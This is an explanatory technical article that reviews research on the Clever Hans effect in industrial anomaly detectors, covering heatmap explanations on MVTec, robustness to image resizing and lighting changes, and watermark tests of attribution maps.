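A factory that makes few faulty bottles has few pictures of faults, and nobody can list every possible fault in advance. Anomaly detection avoids both problems by training a model on normal examples only. The model, called an anomaly detector, scores each new picture by how far it departs from those examples, and the factory rejects items whose pictures score above a chosen threshold.

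These anomaly detectors are separate models from SimCLR, Barlow Twins and CLIP. They score one picture at a time, so each explanation is an ordinary heatmap over that picture rather than links between two pictures. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020) compared such heatmaps with the actual positions of the anomalies and concluded that detectors often give a defective item a high score because of something other than the defect.

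### Pictures with marked defects

The comparison requires data with marked anomalies. MVTec, a collection of factory photographs, includes a mask for each defective item that marks the exact pixels of the defect. The collection covers ten kinds of object, such as bottles and zippers, and five textures, such as wood and leather. *A Survey on Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms for Industrial Images* (2022) lists 3,629 training photographs, all without defects, and 1,725 test photographs of items with and without defects. *Unveiling the Unseen* (2023), a survey of explainable anomaly detection, lists 73 types of defect.

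The second dataset, MNIST-C, applies fifteen kinds of corruption to handwritten digits, such as blurring or an added dotted line. Detectors train on the clean digits, and the marked area consists of the pixels that the corruption changed.

### Three ways to measure a departure from normal

The simplest of the three detectors is a kernel density estimator, which compares a picture $x$ directly with the training pictures $x_j$:

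$$o(x) = -\frac{1}{\gamma} \log \sum_j \exp\left(-\gamma \|x - x_j\|^2\right).$$

The squared distance $\|x - x_j\|^2$ is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding pixels. The formula is a soft minimum, so the nearest training pictures count most, and the constant $\gamma$ sets how much more they count than the others.

The second detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers (512 for MVTec) and rebuilds the picture from them. Its anomaly score is the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt picture. Because it is trained only on normal pictures, it should rebuild defects badly.

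The third, a deep one-class model, passes the image through VGG-16, rescales the resulting features and measures their squared distance from a fixed centre. It relies partly on labels, since VGG-16 was trained on them and Kauffmann and colleagues used some known anomalies to tune the rescaling.

All three scores are based on squared distances, which are sums, so they are easy to divide. For the autoencoder, each pixel's share is its squared reconstruction error. For the density estimator, the method divides the score first among the training pictures, giving the nearest the most, and then among the pixels according to their squared differences. For the deep model, it divides the distance among the features and uses LRP to trace their shares back to the pixels.

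### The Clever Hans score

Kauffmann and colleagues define a detector's Clever Hans score as

$$\text{detection accuracy} - \text{explanation accuracy}.$$

Detection accuracy is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), as in the X-ray studies but in percent. Explanation accuracy is the cosine similarity between the heatmap and the mask. It is 100% if the heatmap covers the marked pixels evenly and nothing else, and 0% if it misses them entirely.

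The density estimator has a detection accuracy of 94.7 on wood and a Clever Hans score of 62.6. Subtracting the score from the accuracy gives an explanation accuracy of 32.1. The same subtraction gives the last column of the table below, which covers the three MVTec categories in which each detector had its highest Clever Hans scores.

| Detector | Category | Detection accuracy | Clever Hans score | Explanation accuracy |
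|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density estimator | Wood | 94.7 | 62.6 | 32.1 |
| Density estimator | Grid | 71.7 | 61.4 | 10.3 |
| Density estimator | Zipper | 61.4 | 53.7 | 7.7 |
| Autoencoder | Bottle | 95.0 | 69.1 | 25.9 |
| Autoencoder | Grid | 74.6 | 66.4 | 8.2 |
| Autoencoder | Wood | 88.5 | 64.8 | 23.7 |
| Deep one-class | Toothbrush | 96.4 | 76.0 | 20.4 |
| Deep one-class | Screw | 86.9 | 75.3 | 11.6 |
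| Deep one-class | Zipper | 92.4 | 74.9 | 17.5 |

The paper shows one MVTec example for each detector. On a piece of wood with small holes, the density estimator's heatmap mostly marks the stripes of the grain. On a bottle photographed from above, with a large contamination in the middle, the autoencoder's heatmap marks fine details near the rim. On a zipper that has come open, the deep model's heatmap marks the line where the fabric meets the white background. The toothbrush has the highest score, but the paper doesn't show its heatmap.

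### What a low overlap can mean

A detector can have a high Clever Hans score even if it barely works. The density estimator's detection accuracy on zippers is 61.4, not far above the 50 expected from guessing, yet zippers are among its three highest Clever Hans scores. Averaged over all fifteen categories, detection accuracy is 63.6 for the density estimator, 63.1 for the autoencoder and 87.9 for the deep model. In four categories, the density estimator tends to rate sound items as more anomalous than defective ones. A Clever Hans strategy gives right answers for the wrong reasons, so the wood and bottle cases matter more than the grid cases, where detection is less accurate.

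Cosine similarity can also give very different heatmaps the same score. A heatmap spread evenly over a tenth of the marked pixels and nowhere else scores √0.1, or about 32%. A heatmap spread evenly over the whole defect and nine times as much defect-free material gets the same score. The first detector might be responding to the edge of a stain, which is a good way to find one, while the second is responding mostly to features unrelated to the stain.

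In at least one of the published Clever Hans cases, the detector doesn't rely on an accidental feature of the data. One MNIST-C corruption turns a band along the border of the picture from black to white. The deep model detects it perfectly, but its explanation accuracy is only 40.3 because the heatmap marks the edges of the band and places where they interact with the digit. Kauffmann and colleagues count this as a Clever Hans effect, but those edges exist only because of the corruption. The detector might miss a band that faded in gradually, which would be a real limitation.

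The wood, bottle and zipper examples are harder to defend in this way because the highlighted areas lie away from the defect. But a heatmap divides up the whole score, while detection depends only on how defective items differ from sound ones. Suppose a picture of wood has 1,000 pixels and a hole covers 10 of them. The pixels in the hole differ from the nearest training picture by 1, and the others differ by 0.2 because of the grain. The hole adds 10 × 1² = 10 to the score and the grain adds 990 × 0.2² = 39.6, so the heatmap puts about four fifths of the score on the grain. If every sound piece scores about 40 for its grain, though, the hole alone lifts the defective piece above a threshold of 45.

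Wood grain causes wrong decisions only if it varies enough between pieces to change how the detector ranks them. Comparing heatmaps of normal and defective items would help to show whether it does, but the published examples are all anomalies. Zippers are more complicated because some of the defects in MVTec are damage to the fabric border, so a detector does need to respond to that area.

### Structure or data

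Kauffmann and colleagues argue that the faults come from the structure of the detectors and not from accidents in the training data. For the density estimator they give a mathematical reason. Pictures have so many pixels that the distances from one picture to all the others tend to become nearly equal. Let $d_j$ be the squared distance from $x$ to training picture $j$, $\bar d$ the average over all $N$ training pictures, and $\delta_j = d_j - \bar d$. Then

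$$o(x) = \bar d - \frac{1}{\gamma} \log \sum_j \exp(-\gamma \delta_j).$$

If every $\gamma\delta_j$ is small, $\exp(-\gamma\delta_j)$ is approximately $1 - \gamma\delta_j$. The $\delta_j$ add up to zero, so the sum is approximately $N$. The average squared distance to a set of points equals the squared distance to their mean, $\bar x$, plus a constant for how widely the points are spread. This gives

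$$o(x) \approx \|x - \bar x\|^2 + \text{constant}.$$

The detector therefore compares each picture with the average training picture. Averaging many pictures of wood blurs away the individual stripes, so the detector counts every stripe on a real piece as abnormal.

The approximation requires $\gamma\delta_j$ to be small, but it can be large even when the distances are nearly equal. Squared distances of 100 and 104 differ by only 4%, but with $\gamma$ = 1 the nearer picture gets 98% of the weight, so the detector compares $x$ with its nearest neighbour instead of the mean. The researchers explain how they chose $\gamma$ but do not give the values. Comparing with the nearest neighbour may not matter much for wood, because no two pieces have the same grain and even the nearest one will differ from $x$ in most of its stripes.

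A later result suggests that the general form of the detector does not alone determine how much it relies on irrelevant features. Kauffmann and colleagues (2024) tested a detector that also takes a soft minimum of squared pixel distances but uses a different rule for setting $\gamma$. Its heatmaps lay largely on the real defects, though the border of the bottle, the stripes of the wood and the bristles of the toothbrush still contributed, mainly through fine detail. The study tested the consequences by changing how the pictures were resized.

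The structural argument about the autoencoder is that an unusual picture can lead to a reconstruction unlike any normal picture, so the differences between the picture and its reconstruction have little to do with the defect. In the bottle example, the network reconstructed the large contamination better than some of the normal detail near the rim. The argument about the deep model is that the features of a network trained to classify leave out some of the variation in its input. This helps the network recognise objects but can also hide the variation that a defect produces.

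These explanations fit the examples, but Kauffmann and colleagues did not test them by varying the training data. They write that the faults persist even with vast amounts of data, yet MVTec has only about 240 training photographs per category.

Several of the same researchers soon explained the wood case differently in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann et al., 2020). The density estimator's heatmap for a piece of wood with a liquid stain again marked the grain, and other pictures of wood showed the same pattern. The researchers inferred that stripes and defects happen to occur together in the test set, which is a fault in the data.

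They then changed the detector so that it in effect blurred each picture horizontally before measuring distances, which weakens vertical stripes. The average cosine similarity between heatmap and mask rose from 0.34 to 0.38, and detection accuracy fell from 94.7 to 87. Ruff and colleagues consider 87 the more realistic estimate of how the detector would perform on new wood.

The fall in accuracy is better evidence than the heatmap that the grain had helped the detector. If the grain had only added a similar amount to every score, weakening it should have left the accuracy unchanged or improved it. But a horizontal blur can also weaken small holes, which would lower the accuracy even if the grain had not helped. Ruff and colleagues write that the blur leaves the anomalies intact, but they don't report checking this separately or testing the detector on wood where stripes and defects are unrelated.

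The two accounts are compatible. A detector trained only on images of sound wood cannot learn to associate stripes with defects the way a classifier can learn to associate a watermark with horses. The detector's structure makes it respond to stripes, and the choice of test images determines whether that response raises its measured accuracy.

### Averaging the three detectors

Since each detector has its own weaknesses, Kauffmann and colleagues tried combining them. They rescaled each detector's scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the training pictures, then averaged the three. A defect that only one detector responds to can still raise the average.

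On MVTec, the combined detector was less accurate than the deep model alone but had a lower Clever Hans score. The researchers rank it first on the two measures together. That ranking is generous because the Clever Hans score includes detection accuracy, so if two detectors have equally good heatmaps, the less accurate one gets the lower score.

In the examples, the combined heatmaps covered a wider range of features and overlapped more often with the defects, although the researchers describe them as still relatively far from the masks. They expect this wider basis to make the detector generalise better, but they did not test any of the four detectors on changed data. The combined detector may not generalise better, because two of the three detectors it averages have average scores close to chance, and a response to wood grain in one of them carries over into the combined result.

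In *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision*, Diaz-Bone, Caraballo and colleagues (2026) later replaced the plain backgrounds in MVTec's ten object categories with random textures. Average scores for six newer detectors fell by 1.8 to 16.7 points.

| Detector | Original background | Random texture | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Flow | 98.1 | 96.3 | −1.8 |
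| PaDiM | 96.9 | 88.3 | −8.6 |
| PatchCore | 98.2 | 89.1 | −9.1 |
| FRE | 97.3 | 80.8 | −16.5 |
| Reverse Distillation | 97.4 | 80.9 | −16.6 |
| MMR | 97.2 | 80.5 | −16.7 |

For zippers, where the 2020 heatmap had marked the line between fabric and background, the results ranged from a loss of 18.5 points to a gain of 1.3. Detectors for the same product can therefore differ greatly in how much the background affects them.

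The experiment does not show that a misplaced heatmap predicts such a loss, because Diaz-Bone and colleagues did not compare the detectors' heatmaps on the original pictures with their later losses. It is also somewhat reasonable for a detector to treat an unfamiliar texture as unusual when it has no information that only the object matters. Masking out the background supplies that information. In their tests on MVTec, adding such a mask to MMR raised detection accuracy only from 98.3 to 98.5, so the background did little harm on the original pictures.

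Other changes would test the cases involving borders more directly. *A Contrastive Teacher-Student Framework for Novelty Detection under Style Shifts* (2025) adds padding of 10% of the width to MVTec's texture pictures and recolours the background behind its objects. Lighting can also affect detectors. According to *SuperAD* (2025), the detector MSFlow lost 51.1% of its score for locating defects when the lighting varied in MVTec AD 2, a harder successor to MVTec.

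### Watermarks in a one-class detector for horses

The heatmaps so far came from a separate explanation method, which may itself be inaccurate. Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*, built a detector whose output is already a heatmap. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the network produces a grid of 28 by 28 numbers, each of which depends only on a patch of at most 62 by 62 pixels. A number $\phi$ contributes

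$$\sqrt{\phi^2 + 1} - 1$$

to the anomaly score. Training makes the total small for normal pictures and large for anomalous ones. Where no real anomalies are available, the researchers use unrelated pictures or add coloured blobs to normal ones.

The experiments on MVTec partly support both sides of the argument about structure and data. They measured the chance that a random defective pixel scores higher in the heatmap than a random defect-free one. Across six versions of the network, widening the patches from 53 to 243 pixels lowered this figure from 0.88 to 0.75, so structure affects where the heatmap falls. But with the structure fixed, adding one marked example of each type of defect to the training data raised the figure from 0.92 to 0.96, and from 0.92 to 0.98 for zippers.

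Liznerski and colleagues then used PASCAL VOC, the source of the watermarked horse pictures. They reversed the usual roles, treating horses as the anomalies and ImageNet pictures as the normal examples, so a sound detector's heatmap should highlight the horse. In some pictures, the actual heatmap highlighted the watermark in the corner instead and gave low values to everything else. In others, it highlighted bars, grids and fences, which are common in pictures of horses jumping or standing in enclosures.

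Each number in the grid depends on a limited patch, so high values in the corner must come from the corner and its surroundings, not from a horse in the middle of the picture. The heatmap is therefore stronger evidence than an LRP map that the watermark contributes to the score, but it doesn't establish how often the watermark decides the outcome. The researchers show selected examples without saying how many of the watermarked pictures behave this way, and they give no accuracy figure for this experiment. They also did not remove the watermark or paste it onto other pictures. Covering it would have been a simple test, because only the numbers for patches that include it would change.

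This detector also had labelled horses to learn from, whereas a detector trained only on undamaged bottles has no comparable labelled examples. It could learn the link between watermark and horse much as an ordinary classifier could. It could also use any other difference between PASCAL VOC and ImageNet, because all the anomalies came from one collection and all the normal pictures from the other. Some COVID-19 detectors were similarly trained on positive and negative X-rays from different sources.

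## Image resizing and missed defects in factory inspection

The misplaced heatmaps of 2020 did not show whether the detectors would fail on new pictures. In their 2024 preprint, Kauffmann and colleagues tested a later detector by shrinking the photographs with a better algorithm, a change that a factory might not notice. The share of defective items that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%.

### D2Neighbors and PatchCore

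Like the density estimator of 2020, the detector, D2Neighbors, scores a picture $x$ by a soft minimum of its pixel distances to the normal training pictures $u_j$. The distance to picture $j$ is

$$d_j = \sum_i |x_i - u_{j,i}|^p .$$

The standard version squares the pixel differences ($p$ = 2), as in 2020. The researchers set the constant $\gamma$ in the soft minimum so that the score effectively uses a quarter of the training pictures. That is about 52 of the 209 bottle pictures or 15 of the 60 toothbrush pictures, by the counts in *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026).

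PatchCore, which *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2021) introduced, compares features instead of pixels. It runs each picture through a network trained on ImageNet labels and takes a list of numbers for each small patch from the middle layers, because the deepest layers are too specialised in ImageNet's own classes. A memory bank holds the lists for patches of normal training pictures. If $\phi_k(x)$ is the list for patch $k$ and $m_j$ is an entry in the bank, the score is

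$$o(x) = \max_k \min_j \|\phi_k(x) - m_j\| .$$

Each patch's score is its distance to the most similar normal patch, and the image's score is the highest patch score. D2Neighbors instead adds up differences across the whole image, so many tiny differences can raise the score as much as one real defect.

### Splitting the score by frequency

An ordinary heatmap shows where in a picture a score comes from, but not whether it comes from a broad stain or fine grain there. To separate the two, Kauffmann and colleagues used the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which expresses a picture as a weighted sum of fixed wave patterns, ranging from uniform grey to the finest checks. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 patterns, as many as it has pixels.

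The first step places the transform and its inverse in front of the detector. Let $v_k$ be pattern $k$, written as a vector with one entry per pixel. The patterns have length one and stand at right angles to one another, so

$$\sum_k v_k v_k^\top = I ,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The inverse restores the picture exactly, and every anomaly score stays the same. The researchers call this addition a virtual layer. It only gives the explanation a place to read off frequencies.

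LRP then divides the score among the training pictures, as it did for the density estimator. Picture $j$ receives a share $R_j$ proportional to $\exp(-\gamma d_j)$.

The last step expands each squared distance. Writing $\Delta$ for $x - u_j$ and inserting the identity matrix gives

$$\|\Delta\|^2 = \Delta^\top \Big(\sum_k v_k v_k^\top\Big) \Delta = \sum_k \sum_{i,i'} \Delta_i\, \Delta_{i'}\, v_{k,i}\, v_{k,i'} .$$

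Each term belongs to one frequency $k$ and one pair of pixels, $i$ and $i'$. The method scales the terms so that they add up to $R_j$, then sums them over the training pictures. Summing over $i'$ gives one heatmap for each frequency. Adding these heatmaps together gives the ordinary heatmap, while summing each one over its pixels gives a single number for each frequency.

If a two-pixel picture differs from a training picture by 3 and 1 in its two pixel values, the squared distance between them is 10. This difference combines a broad pattern, $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, and a fine one, $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$.

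| | Broad pattern | Fine pattern | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Pixel 2 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 2 | 10 |

Four fifths of the distance comes from the broad pattern because both pixels differ in the same direction. For the same reason, pixel 2 gets a negative share of the fine pattern, which has opposite signs at the two pixels. Each pixel's total is still its squared difference, 9 for pixel 1 and 1 for pixel 2, because the terms that combine the two pixels cancel when summed over the frequencies.

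BiLRP also multiplies contributions in pairs and sums the resulting tables. It would produce the same expansion if the encoder's $k$-th output were $v_k \cdot \Delta$ and both input pictures were $\Delta$. But BiLRP sums over the dimensions and keeps the pairs, which show what two pictures have in common, while the researchers here sum over the pairs to keep the dimensions, which are the frequencies. D2Neighbors also has no hidden layers, so its distance can be expanded with plain algebra, without tracing relevance back through a deep network.

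In the frequency analysis of D2Neighbors, the defects showed up mainly in the middle frequencies. Most of the score from outside the defects came from the high frequencies, which contained the printing on capsules, specks on pills, bottle borders, wood stripes and toothbrush bristles.

Like the 2020 heatmaps, these results do not show whether the fine detail helps the detector tell defective items from sound ones. But the analysis does support the prediction that removing the fine detail should lower the scores.

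### Changing how the pictures shrink

The researchers trained both detectors on MVTec photographs shrunk with nearest-neighbour resizing, which keeps one original pixel for every new one and discards the rest. Going from 896 to 224 pixels a side, for example, it keeps one pixel in sixteen, along with any noise in that pixel. To simulate a change after deployment, they then resized the test photographs with antialiasing, which averages neighbouring pixels and smooths out fine noise. A popular software library uses antialiasing by default, so an ordinary update could introduce the same change.

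They measured performance with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of rejected items that are defective) and recall (the share of defective items that the detector rejects). They kept only the five MVTec categories in which D2Neighbors scored above 0.9 on the original pictures. The table adds the F1 score that a factory would get by rejecting every item, calculated from the counts in *Mahalanobis PatchCore*. For example, 63 of the 83 test bottles are defective, so rejecting all 83 gives a precision of 0.76, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.86.

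| Category | Reject everything | D2Neighbors, original | D2Neighbors, changed | PatchCore, original | PatchCore, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Capsule | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Pill | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Toothbrush | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Wood | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Average | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

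D2Neighbors missed one in 25 defective items before the pictures became cleaner and about one in four afterward. Nobody looking at the cleaner pictures would have expected it to miss more defects.

The original scores look less impressive when compared with the first column. Capsules and pills are the only two of MVTec's fifteen categories in which rejecting everything scores above 0.9, and D2Neighbors beats that score by at most about 0.01 in these two. An F1 score of 0.92 with 4% of defects missed also implies a precision of about 0.88. The five test sets hold 403 defective items and only 100 sound ones, so the detector must have rejected roughly half of the sound ones even before the change. The rise in missed defects is still a real failure, but few factories would have used this detector in the first place.

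Most of PatchCore's drop in F1 score comes from toothbrushes, where its score of 0.64 means that it missed between 11 and 16 of the 30 defective ones. In the other four categories, its score fell by only about 0.02 on average.

### How small differences add up

Kauffmann and colleagues expected the size of the loss to depend on the exponent $p$. Suppose a defect changes 10 pixels by 1, while noise changes 1,000 pixels by 0.1. Their contributions to the distance are then as follows:

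| Exponent | Defect | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| $p$ = 1 (ℓ1 norm) | 10 | 100 |
| $p$ = 2 (ℓ2 norm) | 10 | 10 |
| $p$ = 4 (ℓ4 norm) | 10 | 0.1 |

A higher exponent makes small differences count for less, so removing noise should have little effect on a detector that uses one. The average F1 score did fall less with higher exponents, dropping from 0.93 to 0.74 with ℓ1, from 0.92 to 0.80 with ℓ2, and from 0.91 to 0.83 with ℓ4.

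The separate categories support the idea less well.

| Change in F1 | Bottle | Capsule | Pill | Toothbrush | Wood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | −0.02 | −0.46 | −0.11 | −0.10 | −0.22 |
| ℓ2 | −0.05 | −0.18 | −0.01 | −0.08 | −0.26 |
| ℓ4 | −0.09 | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.15 | −0.15 |

The preprint describes ℓ4 as generally the most resilient across all categories, but ℓ4 loses more than ℓ2 in three of the five. Capsules account for nearly all of the difference between the averages, and without them all three versions lose between 0.10 and 0.11. The capsules fit the explanation closely, because their defects are small and they lie on a rough surface that fills the picture with fine noise.

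In the example, ℓ4 should also lose almost nothing, but it lost 0.08. One possible reason is that antialiasing weakens thin defects as well as noise. If the defect's pixels now differ by 0.7 instead of 1, its contribution falls from 10 to 7 under ℓ1, 4.9 under ℓ2 and 2.4 under ℓ4. So ℓ4 suppresses noise, but it also reduces the contribution of a weakened defect the most. This would explain why ℓ4 does worst on toothbrushes, where some defects are single bent bristles.

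### Poorer ranking or a threshold in the wrong place

Suppose that under ℓ2 every sound item scores 10 from noise alone and the defective item scores 20, so a threshold of 15 separates them. If antialiasing halves the noise to 0.05, the noise contributes only 1,000 × 0.05² = 2.5. Sound items now score 2.5 and the defective one 12.5, so the detector misses the defect even though the gap is still 10. Lowering the threshold to 7 would separate them again.

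The preprint explains the failure in much the same way. Antialiasing lowers every picture's score, so more defects fall below the threshold. But the F1 score at a fixed threshold would also fall if the detector had become worse at ranking defective items above sound ones. The AUC would show whether ranking had worsened, because it doesn't depend on a threshold, but the preprint does not report it for this test. The threshold must be at least part of the problem, because D2Neighbors had an F1 score of 0.67 on wood after the change, and any detector can reach 0.86 there by setting its threshold low enough to reject every item.

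The difference matters because a factory can reset a threshold in an afternoon but has to replace a detector that ranks items badly. Efe and Temizel (2026), in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, measured poorer ranking and shifted scores separately for PatchCore and several newer detectors, which had to find missing, extra or wrongly combined parts. They darkened the test pictures by 20% to 60% or zoomed out by 5% to 15%, then computed the AUC within each condition and again over a random mixture of all conditions. A drop in AUC within conditions means poorer ranking, and a further drop in the mixture means that scores shift between conditions.

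| Detector | AUC, unaltered pictures | Loss within conditions | Further loss from mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 75.4 | 7.1 | 2.6 |
| CSAD | 97.7 | 22.7 | 6.9 |
| SALAD | 96.4 | 10.8 | 23.3 |
| Efe and Temizel's classifier | 93.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Separate thresholds for each condition could recover much of SALAD's loss but little of CSAD's or PatchCore's. Darkening and zooming out are different from a new resizing method, so this doesn't show which effect dominated in the MVTec test. Still, given this result, it is risky to assume that PatchCore's lower F1 scores came from the threshold alone.

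Efe and Temizel's own classifier lost less than a point, even though its training included no changes in brightness or zoom. They trained it to distinguish normal pictures from copies in which an image editor had added, removed or swapped parts. Both kinds have the same camera and lighting, so brightness doesn't help the classifier tell them apart. The other three detectors score a picture at least partly by its distance from normal ones, and that distance can grow with any change in appearance.

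### Blurring every picture

Kauffmann and colleagues repaired both detectors by adding a blur that averages over 11 by 11 pixels, with the most weight at the centre. They added it before training, so the detectors process only blurred pictures, both in training and in use.

| Detector | Original resizing | Changed resizing | Blur, original resizing | Blur, changed resizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
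| D2Neighbors, ℓ1 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| D2Neighbors, ℓ2 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| D2Neighbors, ℓ4 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The blur removes the fine noise that one resizing method keeps and the other smooths away. This makes the two sets of pictures nearly identical, so stable scores are expected and don't show that the blur would help with a different change, such as new lighting. Training on antialiased pictures would have been a useful comparison because it might have worked as well as the blur.

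The third column shows that removing fine detail slightly raised D2Neighbors' F1 score on the original pictures for ℓ2 and ℓ4 and lowered it by only 0.01 for ℓ1. The score should have dropped more if many of the detector's correct answers had depended on that detail. For wood under ℓ2 it rose from 0.93 to 0.95, whereas the horizontal blur in the 2020 work had lowered accuracy on wood. Fine detail therefore seems to have inflated the anomaly scores of sound and defective items alike, which leaves the detector vulnerable when conditions change but explains little of its earlier success.

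PatchCore's score rose by 0.05 on the original pictures. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the gap between their PatchCore scores and the published ones mainly to the resizing method, so noise from nearest-neighbour resizing had probably lowered the detector's scores from the start. Other work confirms that preprocessing choices matter even when training and test pictures are treated the same way. In *Tailored Transformation Invariance for Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2025), choices such as whether to preserve a picture's proportions moved the average detection score between 91.2% and 96.3%. In *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025), which compared input sizes across twelve product categories, going from 256 to 512 pixels a side raised PatchCore's AUC from 91.6 to 94.1 but lowered that of another detector, Reverse Distillation, from 90.7 to 82.5.

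The researchers chose the repair and the test after the frequency analysis had pointed to fine detail, so both target it. For D2Neighbors, the test is a reasonable check of the explanation, which correctly predicted that removing fine detail would lower scores and cause missed defects. The test provides little evidence of how often detectors fail in factories, where image changes are not chosen to match a known weakness. A second change that the explanation predicted to be harmless would have made the check stronger.

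The researchers analysed explanations only for D2Neighbors, not for PatchCore. They suggest that PatchCore responds strongly to the bristles of a toothbrush and that antialiasing makes thin bent bristles too faint for its feature network to detect, but they did not test this. They also argue that anomaly detectors lack the noise filtering that supervised networks learn. PatchCore fits this argument poorly, because its features come from a network trained with labels and it still lost accuracy.

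### Newer detectors under changed lighting

The best detectors are now nearly perfect on the original MVTec pictures. Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues (2025) therefore released a harder collection in *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset*, with more than 8,000 pictures from eight inspection tasks. It includes transparent and overlapping objects, very small defects and real changes in lighting.

A 2025 competition used this collection to test robustness. One hidden test set has the same lighting as the training pictures, and another shows the same scenes with lighting drawn at random from four to six conditions. The table gives pixel-level F1 scores, which measure how well a detector marks the defective area. The scores for SuperADD come from *SuperADD* by Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues (2026), and the rest come from the organisers' report, *From Benchmarks to Reality* by Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues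 (2025).

| Detector | Training lighting | Mixed lighting | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperADD (2026) | 57.4% | 54.4% | 5% |
| ISVL (2025 winner) | 53.8% | 51.4% | 4% |
| SuperAD | 47.8% | 43.2% | 10% |
| Reverse Distillation | 18.1% | 16.7% | 8% |
| SimpleNet | 17.7% | 8.7% | 51% |
| EfficientAD | 15.4% | 8.0% | 48% |
| PatchCore | 3.7% | 3.4% | 8% |

The best new detectors lose little when the lighting varies, while SimpleNet and EfficientAD lose about half their score. These losses somewhat understate the effect of new lighting, because some pictures in the mixed set keep the original lighting. A good average can also include categories with very low scores. SuperADD's score for metal cans fell from 11.6% to 0.4%, while its score for rice rose slightly.

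PatchCore's small loss means little because its F1 score starts at only 3.7%. That low score also reflects its threshold more than its ability to find defects. AU-PRO avoids relying on a single threshold by averaging the overlap with the defects over all thresholds that wrongly mark few defect-free pixels. *Reproducing INP-Former* (Liang and Osorio Rivera, 2026) lists AU-PRO scores of 41.9% for PatchCore and 40.0% for EfficientAD on the same hidden images with the training lighting. The two detectors rank pixels about equally well, although EfficientAD's F1 score is four times as high. With mixed lighting, PatchCore's AU-PRO score falls to 35.8% and EfficientAD's to 25.3%.

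SuperADD is based on PatchCore and likewise compares patches with a memory bank, but it uses a much newer feature network. To prepare it for changed lighting, Roming and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of the training pictures by random factors between 0.8 and 1.2. To set the threshold without defective pictures, they held back an eighth of the normal training pictures, took the 95th percentile of those pictures' patch scores, and multiplied it by 1.3 to 1.5.

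Lighting explains only part of the difficulty. Liang and Osorio Rivera retrained INP-Former, the basis of several entries in the 2025 competition, and got an AUC of 99.7 on MVTec but 63.4 on MVTec AD 2. The AUC was only 68.2 on the MVTec AD 2 pictures with regular lighting, so the harder products and defects account for most of the gap. It was 64.2 on underexposed pictures and 69.3 on overexposed ones. These figures come from one training run and at most 12 normal pictures per product and condition, so differences of a point or two may be chance. The combined AUC of 63.4 is lower than the AUC for any single lighting condition, which suggests that lighting also shifts the model's scores, much as it did for SALAD.

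Antialiasing caused missed defects because it removed detail that had been adding to the scores. New lighting often causes false alarms instead. *NFAD* (2026) reports that changes in illumination, viewpoint or camera make normal items look unfamiliar, which triggers these false alarms. A factory that tracks only its rejection rate would quickly notice a rise caused by false alarms, but might see a fall caused by missed defects as an improvement.

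Han, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, correct the features before scoring, using up to eight pictures, taken in the new conditions, of items known to be sound. At each position in the picture, they find the directions in which the features of these pictures differ. They then remove those directions from the features of the pictures being scored and, for detectors such as PatchCore, from the stored training features. Like the blur, this discards a source of variation in advance, but the pictures of sound items determine what to discard.

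On MVTec AD 2, the correction raised PatchCore's AUC from 68.7 to 83.6. The gain was only 2.2 points on AeBAD-S, which varies the background, lighting and viewpoint. On two datasets without deliberate changes, the AUC changed by −0.3 and +4.0 points. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot distinguish variation caused by lighting from ordinary variation among defect-free items. A defect that alters the features in the same directions would become harder to detect.

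## Whether a highlighted watermark shows that a model relies on it

Anyone can check the frequency analysis of D2Neighbors with algebra, but the explanations for CLIP and the other encoders depend on LRP maps of deep networks, which are much harder to verify. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested such maps on a watermark they had added. The maps highlighted the watermark almost as strongly when it carried no information about the label as when it did.

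### Cats and dogs with an added watermark

The researchers took 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the collection. In the confounded version, a translucent logo with lettering appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the balanced version, it appeared on half of each, and the third version had no logos. They trained small convolutional networks on each version and tested every network on all three. The table gives the AUC, averaged over 25 training runs.

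| Training pictures | Confounded test | Balanced test | No watermark in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks in the first row used the watermark, since their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it appeared equally often on cats and dogs. Those trained on balanced pictures did equally well on all three tests.

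A useful heatmap should reflect this difference. Clark and colleagues made two copies of each test picture, one with the watermark and one without, and applied five common heatmap methods to both. Two were variants of LRP with the settings Lapuschkin and colleagues had used. LRP-ε adds a small constant to the denominators for stability, and LRP-αβ treats positive and negative contributions separately. The researchers divided the average importance of a pixel in the watermark area by that of a pixel in the whole picture, ignoring signs. A ratio of 1 means that the heatmap emphasizes this area no more than the rest of the picture.

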